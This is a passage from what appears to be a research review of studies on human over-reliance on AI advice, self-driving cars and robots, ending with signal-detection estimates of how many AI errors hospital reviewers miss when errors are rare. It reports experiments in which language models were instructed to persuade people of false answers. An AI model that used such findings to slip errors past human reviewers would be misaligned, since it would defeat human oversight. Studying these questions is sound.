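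Students were also no better at resisting false claims than true ones. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded students 82 percent of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76 percent when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. Twenty-four students heard it argue for a false answer after seeing it be right four times, and it persuaded 96 percent of them.

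People can learn from an adviser's mistakes only if they find out about them. Jones and colleagues report that, across four experiments, people who received feedback followed consistently right advisers 67 percent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 percent. The 21 percent is well below the first experiment's 61 percent, perhaps because the third and fourth experiments ended on a question that the participant had felt sure about. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so a record of being wrong did not make people less likely to follow an adviser. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice aren't told afterwards whether it was right.

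In the third experiment, conversations with GPT-4.5 were substantially more persuasive than a fixed line of text stating the adviser's answer. A scripted simulation that displays only a label may therefore underestimate how often people would accept the same error from a chatbot. But GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant, so these conversations may overestimate that rate.

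Trust can change from one piece of advice to the next. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 fictional patients from their symptoms, and asked laypeople to answer 30 school science questions. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a recommendation with a confidence score and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

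Software, not an AI, generated the recommendations in the main experiments. For each problem, it drew a random confidence score between 50 and 95 percent and made the recommendation right with that probability. A recommendation shown with 80 percent confidence was right 80 percent of the time. In a second version for the science questions, the simulated AI was overconfident, meaning its recommendations were right less often than the scores implied.

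The doctors accepted 26 percent of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. These rates cover only recommendations that differed from the doctor's own first diagnosis. Doctors with low trust also rejected more of the right diagnoses that contradicted theirs, 68 percent compared with 40 percent at other times.

The doctors saw accurate confidence scores, which would have averaged about 66 percent for wrong recommendations and about 75 percent for right ones. Many products don't give users this clue. The researchers also didn't assign doctors to levels of trust, so something else, such as doubts about their own knowledge, may have led doctors both to report high trust and to accept errors.

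Srinivasan and Thomason then had the simulated assistant respond to the user's last trust rating. It gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance (both over-reliance and under-reliance) by up to 38 percent. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The adjustments also worked with a real language model. They are hard to use in practice because they depend on users rating their trust after every answer, and the researchers could not predict trust accurately from behaviour alone.

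### Radiologists and nurses

Experienced professionals can also accept a lot of wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI but actually scripted. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

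When the AI's suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 percent, which means the two groups made errors on about 80 and 54 percent of those mammograms. These error rates are only upper limits on how often they accepted a false suggestion, because some of their wrong ratings may have differed from the AI's.

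The doctors studied by Srinivasan and Thomason accepted wrong advice far less often, perhaps partly because they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, whereas the radiologists rated each image with the suggestion already in view. The tasks also differ in that neighbouring BI-RADS categories have no sharp boundary between them, so a wrong rating can look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

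In a 2025 study by Morey, Rayo and Woods, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases with help from AI predictions of imminent emergencies. The researchers chose cases on which the predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. Participants did better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and worse when they were most misleading. The study measured how well participants judged the patients, so it doesn't show what share of wrong predictions they accepted. But researchers can use this method to study bad advice without having to invent it, because they choose cases by how well the algorithm handles them.

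### Why the rates differ

The headline figures count different things, and people had very different chances of catching the errors.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | What the main figure counts | How people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | GPT-4o with hidden instructions | Wrong answers adopted after opening the chat | Work out the puzzle |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Natural errors, mostly replayed | Right answers, with and without AI | Remember the film or search elsewhere |
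| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 with planted misinformation | Errors left in the finished work | Reread the article or search the web; common sense for the quiz |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4.5 told to argue for an answer | Students won over on a question they were unsure about | Reason it through |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Random draws by software | Switches to wrong advice that contradicted a first answer | Use medical knowledge and the confidence score |

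The effort needed to check an answer probably explains some of the variation. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers because it makes checking easier. An explanation on its own can lead people to accept more answers, right and wrong, because it makes an answer feel complete but no easier to check.

General warnings had little effect in the reviewed studies. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. The laboratory warnings about the false tissue-sample advice had a clearer effect, perhaps because one gave an exact error rate.

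Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly all the studies measure reliance, while few directly measure whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. Most of this evidence therefore can't show whether people who accepted wrong advice never checked it or checked it and missed the error.

The choice of questions matters even more. The film study chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so its drop in accuracy from 27.5 to 9.2 percent can't be used to estimate how AI affects people's accuracy in general, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't present it that way. They also checked three more advanced models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

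The puzzle experiment shows how much the mix of right and wrong advice affects the overall result. People solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles when the model was right, 31.5 percent when it was wrong, and 45.8 percent without it. If the model is right a proportion $p$ of the time, access to it makes no difference on average when

$$71.0\,p + 31.5\,(1-p) = 45.8,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.36. A model that was right on 80 percent of the puzzles would raise accuracy to about 63 percent, even if people were just as gullible about its errors. This assumes that they would treat a better model the same way, which they might not. Advice from language models did help on balance in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), where average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent after participants read the models' analyses.

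Selecting the AI's failures therefore exaggerates the overall harm, but not necessarily how often people accept each error. It could even understate that rate, because an assistant that is nearly always right would earn more trust. The students who gave in most often were those whose adviser had a perfect record.

Selecting questions that people find hard is more likely to inflate the acceptance rate. The film questions were hard for people as well as for the model, and the final question in the first adviser experiment was one the student had been unsure about. In both cases, people had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. A clinician reviewing a discharge summary can compare it with the patient's record, so neither figure is a good guide to how often clinicians would accept wrong advice in that setting. The closest match is the summary of the sneezing article, where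 participants also had the source on screen, but Liu and colleagues published no average for that task.

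## What happens when a hidden operator stands in for a car or robot?

Unlike the advice experiments, many studies of cars and robots still use a hidden operator. In these studies, researchers often let the machine work well for a long time and then have it fail once, rather than showing each participant many wrong outputs.

### How to make a car seem to drive itself

Researchers usually give the car a second driver. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a Volvo with an extra steering wheel and pedals in front of the middle back seat, out of the participant's sight. *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads* (Streubel, 2020) lists three people in such a car: a participant who drives when the automation is off, a wizard who drives when it is supposedly on, and an experiment leader who supervises. In pedestrian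 studies, researchers instead hide the driver from people outside the car.

A human wizard can't drive indefinitely. Streubel's motorway route in Gothenburg alternated between stretches with and without "automation", partly to limit the wizard's time at the wheel. Wizards also struggle to put a car in exactly the same position for every participant, which matters if researchers want everyone to face the same emergency.

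Streubel notes that researchers have to study critical events on test tracks, where they can keep other traffic away, use soft obstacles, program the movements of the car in front, and seat a safety driver in the back. The easiest failure to stage is inaction: the car continues along its lane as if it hadn't detected the obstacle, and nobody has to perform a dangerous manoeuvre.

### A garbage bag after half an hour

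In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) staged this kind of failure on a rural test track near Gothenburg. Their three experiments involved 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was supervised, meaning that the driver remained responsible and had to step in when necessary.

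After the test car had driven almost flawlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The driver then had about three seconds to respond. Attentive drivers could have seen the obstacle earlier, when it was briefly visible from a crest in the road.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers got only short instructions, including the claim that the car could drive itself for the whole route. The car braked for the balloon by itself, and only six drivers steered away. During the drive, more than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the balloon appeared.

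In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver about the obstacle. The drivers received reminders whenever they looked away from the road for too long, and some also received reminders to hold the wheel.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Watch the road | Car | 15 | 3 |
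| Classroom training | Watch the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed. The classroom training took half an hour and included a video about obstacles the car would not detect, but 27 percent of the drivers who received it still crashed.

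### Was a hidden person driving?

The published accounts of these experiments differ on who controlled the car. According to Victor and colleagues, special software followed the road, held the speed and kept a constant distance from the car in front. Two test leaders also rode in the car, one as a backup safety driver and the other as an "interaction wizard". In the second experiment, the wizard watched the driver's face on video and triggered reminders that supposedly came from an automatic attention monitor.

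Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They describe the car as using a Wizard-of-Oz method, with a safety driver in the back seat. Pipkorn's thesis adds that a test driver could control the car with the hidden wheel and pedals.

Victor and colleagues describe more specifically what steered the car, so the most likely reading is that software drove and a person simulated the attention monitor. The hidden controls may have been the safety driver's backup, though neither Pipkorn nor Victor and colleagues confirm this. Participants would have had much the same experience whether software or a person drove, since the car drove well and then failed to respond to the obstacle. But the 28 percent figure is weak evidence about how people respond to a human wizard's driving, because software may have been driving.

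### What the drivers saw, did and expected

Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to time each driver's reactions. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. But of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never began to steer, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. A monitor that tracked only gaze would have classified nearly all 76 drivers as attentive.

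Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't seem to help. Nine of the 30 classroom-trained drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash. The rule didn't make people steer earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that it might still help in other situations, such as when a car drifts out of its lane.

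Interviews after the drive suggest why people watched the obstacle approach and did nothing. Of those who crashed, 95 percent had expected the car to act, although their instructions said otherwise. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop." The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers who gave high ratings, and none of the 26 who gave low ratings crashed.

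However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag may say they trusted the car because that explains why they did nothing, and someone who swerved may say they didn't trust it because that explains why they steered away. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as evidence that trust caused the crashes.

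Some drivers may also have done nothing because they knew they were safe. When Victor and colleagues interviewed the five who crashed in the second experiment, two said they had decided not to intervene, and some of the answers mentioned that this was a controlled test in which a collision probably wouldn't be dangerous. Pipkorn and colleagues doubt that anyone could make the event much more realistic without an ethically troubling risk of a real crash.

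Nobody in these experiments drove towards the obstacle without automation, so we don't know how many drivers would have hit it anyway. The stricter definition of over-reliance requires a comparison with driving unaided. Most drivers avoided the obstacle, so it was avoidable. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to avoid hazards significantly later when supervising automation than when driving themselves. It's therefore reasonable to attribute some of the 21 crashes to the automation, but not to assume that it caused all of them.

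### A car that avoids the box by itself

Drivers can also make the opposite mistake and interfere with a car that is working properly. A team from Virginia Tech and Ford tested this form of under-reliance with 36 people in a modified Ford Edge (*Do you trust me?*, 2023). The wizard steered from the back seat while the car's adaptive cruise control managed the speed, and a second experimenter used a laptop to change the dashboard display.

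Participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving and two levels of apparent automation. At the higher level, they didn't have to watch the road or keep their hands on the wheel. They then moved to a test track, supposedly to experience everything the system could do. On the second lap, with the higher level switched on, they followed another car towards a cardboard box. For some participants, their Ford braked and stopped about nine metres short of the box while the car in front swerved. For the others, their Ford swerved and the car in front braked. Participants didn't need to do anything in either case.

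Of the 34 participants with usable video, only two intervened, both safely, while 11 reached for the steering wheel. Most of the 34 were looking ahead when the manoeuvre began, so they hadn't simply missed it. The manoeuvres were fairly gentle, though, and more people might have intervened if the car had braked or swerved violently.

The team concludes that most participants trusted the system after only a couple of hours, but the participants may instead have trusted the experimenter in the rear seat. Before the drive, a researcher had told them that this experimenter had a second set of controls and could take over for safety or "augment the automation if needed". Nobody asked participants afterwards who or what they thought had been driving. The team acknowledges that the experimenters' presence may have affected the results.

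A driver who never touches the controls would get a perfect result in this test but would hit the garbage bag in the other. To find out whether people can tell when the car needs help, researchers would have to stage both events for similar groups of drivers with the same instructions. They couldn't find out by combining the existing results, because the Volvo drivers were responsible for watching the road and the Ford drivers were allowed to look away.

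### Following a robot in a fire

In the Volvo experiments, most drivers had seen no failure before the obstacle appeared. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, studied how people respond to a machine after seeing it make mistakes. A robot guided each participant to a conference room. Georgia Tech, where the team worked, says a hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some participants, the researcher steered it into the wrong room first and had it circle twice before going on. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

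Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. According to a description quoted by Schneier (2016) in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the participant then opened the door to find the robot lit up in red, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

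All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. The team then tried more serious failures with other participants. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit.

Only mistakes during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot, according to a passage from the paper quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Even then, some people followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

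The 37 people who followed the robot weren't necessarily over-relying on it. The hallway was full of smoke and a guide robot might have had information they didn't, so going to a back exit wasn't obviously a mistake. Heading for a dark, blocked room is a much clearer case of over-reliance, but only a few participants faced that choice.

The team also considered that participants might have sensed there was no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Georgia Tech Research Institute also reported that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In the team's earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes.

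### What a single failure can measure

In most of the advice studies, errors were common enough for participants to come to expect them. For example, the model in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time. The Volvo drivers, by contrast, had half an hour of evidence that the car could cope, so the obstacle tested an expectation they had built up through use. This makes them more like someone whose real assistant has worked well for weeks, although 30 minutes is still a short time.

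The Volvo drivers also had to realise, without being asked, that they had a decision to make, and doing nothing counted as accepting the car's behaviour. In an advice study, each recommendation comes with a question that prompts participants to think.

Another experiment in Pipkorn's thesis suggests that a prompt can make a large difference. This time the car supposedly needed no supervision, and it prompted the driver to take over shortly before some roadworks came into view. All the drivers (17, according to Streubel) took over, and none crashed. The prompt may not account for the whole improvement, since the obstacle and the instructions also differed from those in the garbage-bag experiments.

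Single-failure designs therefore suit AI systems that act without waiting for approval. As with the Volvo, the user of an assistant that files documents or sends messages by itself has to notice that something is wrong and interrupt it. Asking people to accept or reject each output would remove much of that difficulty from the test.

### The cost of a single failure

Each driver provides only one useful observation, which is whether they crashed. With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate is about 18 to 38 percent. Comparisons between smaller groups are much less certain. A difference of nine crashes in 30 versus seven in 30 is compatible with a hands-on-wheel rule preventing 16 crashes per 100 drivers or causing 29 more. The experiment shows that holding the wheel doesn't guarantee a response, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

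Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a rule that cut the crash rate from 28 to 14 percent. Each of the 260 would have to drive for half an hour on a closed track, with staff in the car and a second vehicle in front.

Researchers also can't separate differences between people from chance with only one observation per person. A crash rate of 28 percent could mean that every driver has a 28 percent chance of missing such an obstacle, or that 28 percent of drivers would always miss it and the rest never would. In the first case, the manufacturer would have to change the car, because all drivers would be equally at risk. In the second, it could try to identify the drivers at risk and train them or keep the feature from them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to observe each person in at least two comparable failures.

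But a second failure is less of a surprise, because a participant who has seen one garbage bag knows what the study is about and watches for the next. Victor and colleagues asked participants not to tell their coworkers what had happened, since a warning could have spoiled the surprise for someone else. For the same reason, researchers need separate groups of drivers to fairly compare driving with and without the hands-on-wheel rule.

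The 16 drivers who had only the manual faced two failures. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane and eventually steered back if the driver didn't correct it. Six drivers let it drift, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not help with another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes. A simpler possibility is that drivers who waited for the car to correct itself learned that they didn't need to intervene.

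First reactions may also differ from those of experienced users. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues conclude in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* that drivers need repeated practice before they can take over with ease. A test with one failure measures people before they've had that practice, so it is better suited to studying how they respond to a product's first serious mistake than to later ones.

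The hospital team would face the same trade-off if it gave each of its 30 clinicians a single wrong draft after a long run of correct ones. If 12 signed it, the over-reliance rate would again be 40 percent, but the confidence interval would run from 22 to 58 percent, compared with 30 to 50 percent when each clinician saw eight errors. The team would learn more about how clinicians respond to an unexpected error, but would have too little data to compare two displays or identify which kinds of error clinicians miss.

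## Does the rate of injected errors change how many people catch?

The hospital team put errors in 20 percent of its drafts so that every clinician would receive eight wrong drafts out of 40. Suppose the finished assistant gets only 2 percent of its drafts wrong. If the team had scattered errors at that rate, each clinician would have received 0.8 wrong drafts on average, and about 45 percent of the clinicians would have received none. Clinicians would have reviewed about 24 wrong drafts in the whole study. If they missed the errors in 40 percent of those, the confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 20 to 60 percent.

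A clinician has to review 400 drafts to encounter eight errors at a 2 percent rate. At three minutes per draft, that takes 20 hours per person, or 600 hours instead of 60 for all 30 clinicians.

The higher error rate makes the study affordable, but it may change how people behave. A clinician who has caught three wrong doses in an hour has much more reason to check the next one than a clinician who has just signed 100 correct drafts. If people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, the study will overestimate how well oversight will work in the real hospital.

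### Do more errors make people warier?

People become less willing to use a tool after watching it fail more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of the attempts (10, 30 or 50 percent). Participants guessed before each attempt whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards saw a summary of how often it had failed.

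They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each successful one. For each task, the software drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Participants do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60 percent chance of success should bid 30 cents. If they bid more, they might pay over 30 cents, and if they bid less, they might miss a chance to buy for under 30 cents.

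The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. These differences are statistically significant but small. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had watched, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents compared with the actual drop of six. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the participant's own prompt and on how hard the new diagram was.

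Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. They expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because people would find those diagrams easy. The mean bid was 23 cents when the errors fell on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they fell on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors if the errors had been on simple diagrams.

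The bids measure whether people choose to use a tool, but not whether they catch its errors. Participants saw whether each demonstration had succeeded, so they never had to spot a failure themselves. The experiment supports the idea that frequent errors make people wary, but wary people may not be better at finding a wrong dose.

### Why people miss rare things

In visual search studies, where people look for a target among other objects, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review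 of baggage screening, explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether the effect extends to moving scenes. Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and reported whether they saw a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each driver did one session with more hazards and one with fewer, on different days.

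| Feedback during the task | Hazards missed when they were more common | Hazards missed when they were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% (in half of clips) | 39.7% (in 4% of clips) |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (in half of clips) | 25.6% (in 4% of clips) |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% (in half of clips) | 26.6% (in 4% of clips) |
| After every clip | 36.6% (in 10% of clips) | 56.9% (in 1% of clips) |

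In the first experiment, people's ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic (their sensitivity) did not change significantly. Their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, so a clip had to look much more dangerous before they reported a hazard. They also raised fewer false alarms (1.4 percent of safe clips, compared with 8.6 percent). Letting people correct a mistaken key press didn't remove the effect.

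In the last experiment, a briefing didn't significantly change participants' results either. Half of them read about the prevalence effect and the reminder that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it," and the other half did not. The hospital therefore can't count on a training slide about rare errors to keep clinicians alert.

In the third row of the table, the drivers got no feedback on each clip and missed about as many rare hazards as common ones. Clinicians rarely learn straight away whether they were right to sign a draft, so those at the hospital might not miss rare errors more often than common ones either.

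However, people may also behave this way without feedback if they know the target is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students got no feedback during the main task, but they knew the share of cancerous cells in each block. When it was 10 percent, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. The drivers without feedback knew only that hazards would be relatively rare.

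Clinicians can also give themselves feedback, as Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest drivers do when they realise they didn't need to brake. A clinician who looks up a suspicious dose and finds it correct learns that the assistant was right again, and may stop looking after 50 such checks.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to make people better at finding rare targets, including having them work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one raised detection, which was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also raised false alarms. A study with 20 percent errors resembles one of these bursts, particularly if clinicians learn when they have missed something, so it may make them more alert than they are in ordinary work.

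### Do people overlook more errors when an AI makes fewer?

Spotting an AI's error differs from spotting a weapon in a suitcase, because the AI also offers an answer that the person can accept. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this, run at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Participants looked for a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. In four of the experiments, a mock machine-learning model drew a box around what it had supposedly identified as a T.

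The mock model could box the wrong shape when there was no T, leave a real T unmarked, or box the wrong shape and miss a real T in the same image. Participants knew the model might not always be accurate and received no feedback. In the second experiment, the model was right between 50 and 95 percent of the time. The later experiments used accuracy rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent and varied the mix of errors or the instructions.

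The table shows the share of the model's errors that people responded to correctly. The rows for Experiments 4 and 5 come from the groups whose instructions treated all images or all errors as equally important.

| Experiment and type of error | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: wrong shape boxed | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| 2: T left unmarked | 66% | 67% | 52% |
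| 3: wrong shape boxed (the only error type) | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| 3: T left unmarked (the only error type) | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 4: wrong shape boxed | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| 4: T left unmarked | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| 5: wrong shape boxed | 49% | 64% | 63% |
| 5: T left unmarked | 35% | 35% | 41% |

Experiment 2 fits the prevalence effect fairly well. People only had to look at the letter inside a wrong box to reject it, and nearly everyone rejected wrong boxes when the model was often wrong. They did so significantly less often when the model was 95 percent accurate than when it was 50 percent accurate.

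The results of the later experiments are much less clear. The decline in the two rows from Experiment 3 was not statistically significant. In other groups from that experiment, as the model improved, people found fewer unmarked Ts if most of its errors were unmarked Ts, but caught more wrong boxes if most were wrong boxes. In Experiment 5, people were worst at rejecting wrong boxes when the model was least accurate.

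Matzen and colleagues point out that everyone in Experiment 2 had a record of high-quality work on the recruitment platform, which the later experiments didn't require. Many of the later participants caught few errors no matter how accurate the model was, which may have left less room for its accuracy to make a difference. The lack of feedback may also have weakened the effect, as it did for the drivers. In Experiments 2, 4 and 5, people whose model was 90 percent accurate each saw only four errors of each type, so the averages for those groups are imprecise.

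People's beliefs about the model's accuracy may matter as much as its real accuracy. Among people who saw the 50 percent accurate model, those who later overestimated its accuracy had responded correctly to 67 percent of its errors, compared with 85 percent for those who estimated it correctly. Overconfidence in the model could have made people careless, or missing errors could have led them to think the model was more accurate than it was.

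More accurate models did improve people's overall accuracy. In Experiment 2, participants classified 87 percent of images correctly with the worst model and 97 percent with the best, compared with 80 percent for people working without a model in Experiment 1.

### Does it matter when the errors come?

Two studies can have the same error rate but place the errors differently. The hospital team kept its first five drafts correct because early failures might put people off. Some evidence supports this precaution. Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a system more, and made more mistakes, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

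Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no such pattern in their own much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They call it a Wizard-of-Oz study, although the task as they describe it needs no live operator. Each participant checked ten tables, and the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. According to the abstract of the published version, whether those suggestions were correct made no meaningful difference to performance.

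The effort of correcting an error mattered more. Participants who had to type the correct figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. Existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. The hospital's clinicians have to edit a draft to correct it, so the design of the editing screen could affect their detection rate more than the quality of the first few drafts does.

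Early errors can also make people wary only if they notice them. A participant who accepted all three wrong figures would have had the same first impression as one who saw three correct figures, unless something later revealed the mistakes.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues made the error obvious and asked participants how much they trusted the classifier. The 364 participants watched a simulated classifier label 14 images for a military security team or for social media moderators. The classifier either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust averaged 3.11 out of 5 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the error came last and was severe. The significant differences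 between individual conditions all occurred in the military scenario.

Participants gave these ratings just after the last image, so a late error was fresh in their minds. The study didn't measure whether people caught the errors, and lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to stop relying on a system. Freel and colleagues mention older research by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

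There is too little evidence on timing to justify a particular correction for the hospital. It makes sense to vary where the errors fall, as the team did after its first five drafts, and check whether clinicians catch more of them towards the end.

### From 20 percent to 2 percent

Suppose the hospital's real assistant writes 10,000 drafts a year and 2 percent of them, or 200, are wrong. If clinicians miss 40 percent of those, as they did in the study, 80 wrong drafts reach the family doctor.

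This calculation assumes that clinicians check just as carefully when errors are ten times rarer. Signal detection theory gives a way to find out what happens if they don't. For someone with the clinicians' sensitivity of 1.90 who counts a missed error and a rejected correct draft as equally bad, the formula for the best criterion at an error rate of $p$ becomes

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{1.90}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right),$$

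and the share of errors they catch is

$$H = \Phi\left(\frac{1.90}{2} - c^{*}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. At a 20 percent error rate, $c^{*}$ is 0.73 and this ideal observer catches about 59 percent of the errors, almost the same as the clinicians. At 2 percent, $c^{*}$ rises to 2.05 and the observer catches only about 14 percent. About 173 of the 200 errors then get through.

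This observer misses more errors because accepting more drafts reduces its total mistakes. If clinicians kept the criterion they used in the study, they would catch 120 errors and miss 80, but they would also reject 5 percent of the 9,800 correct drafts, adding 490 false alarms. They would make 570 mistakes in all. The ideal observer makes about 186, of which only 13 are false alarms.

Even if missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct draft, the ideal observer catches a much smaller share of errors when they are rare. The share falls from 92 percent at the 20 percent error rate to 55 percent at the 2 percent rate.

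People adjust less than an ideal observer would. When hazards fell from 50 to 4 percent of clips, the criterion of the drivers who received feedback rose by 0.75. An ideal observer with the same sensitivity would have raised it by about 1.3, so the drivers made a little under 60 percent of the ideal adjustment. When hazards fell from 10 to 1 percent, the criterion rose by 0.63 among people who did the 10 percent session first and by 0.26 among those who did it second, compared with an ideal rise of about 1.

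| How clinicians respond when the rate falls to 2 percent | Errors caught | Errors that get through, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| They don't change | 60% | 80 |
| They adjust as far as the drivers did between 50 and 4 percent | 31% | 138 |
| They adjust ideally, with both kinds of mistake equally bad | 14% | 173 |

The middle row applies a result about glimpses of traffic to medical document review, so it shows a plausible size for the effect, not a forecast. The first row may be closer to the truth if clinicians get no feedback and don't know how often the assistant is wrong. All three rows also assume that sensitivity stays the same, and if it fell, even more errors would get through. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, sensitivity did fall when targets were rare, though far less than the criterion shifted.

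The hospital is still better off with a more accurate assistant. At a 20 percent error rate, 10,000 drafts would contain 2,000 errors, and the equal-cost observer would miss about 826 of them, compared with 173 at 2 percent. The danger is that the hospital will expect only 80 missed errors at the 2 percent rate.

The number of drafts matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an argument about the limits of human review, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Managers at the hospital might similarly respond to the assistant by giving each clinician more summaries to sign and less time for each.

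### Can researchers get enough data at a realistic rate?

One approach is to run the study at several error rates and extrapolate. The team could give separate groups 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent errors and see how the share they miss changes. The extrapolation has to use a suitable scale, however. If sensitivity is constant and the criterion moves in proportion to the ideal one, the miss rate $M$ should follow a straight line in this form:

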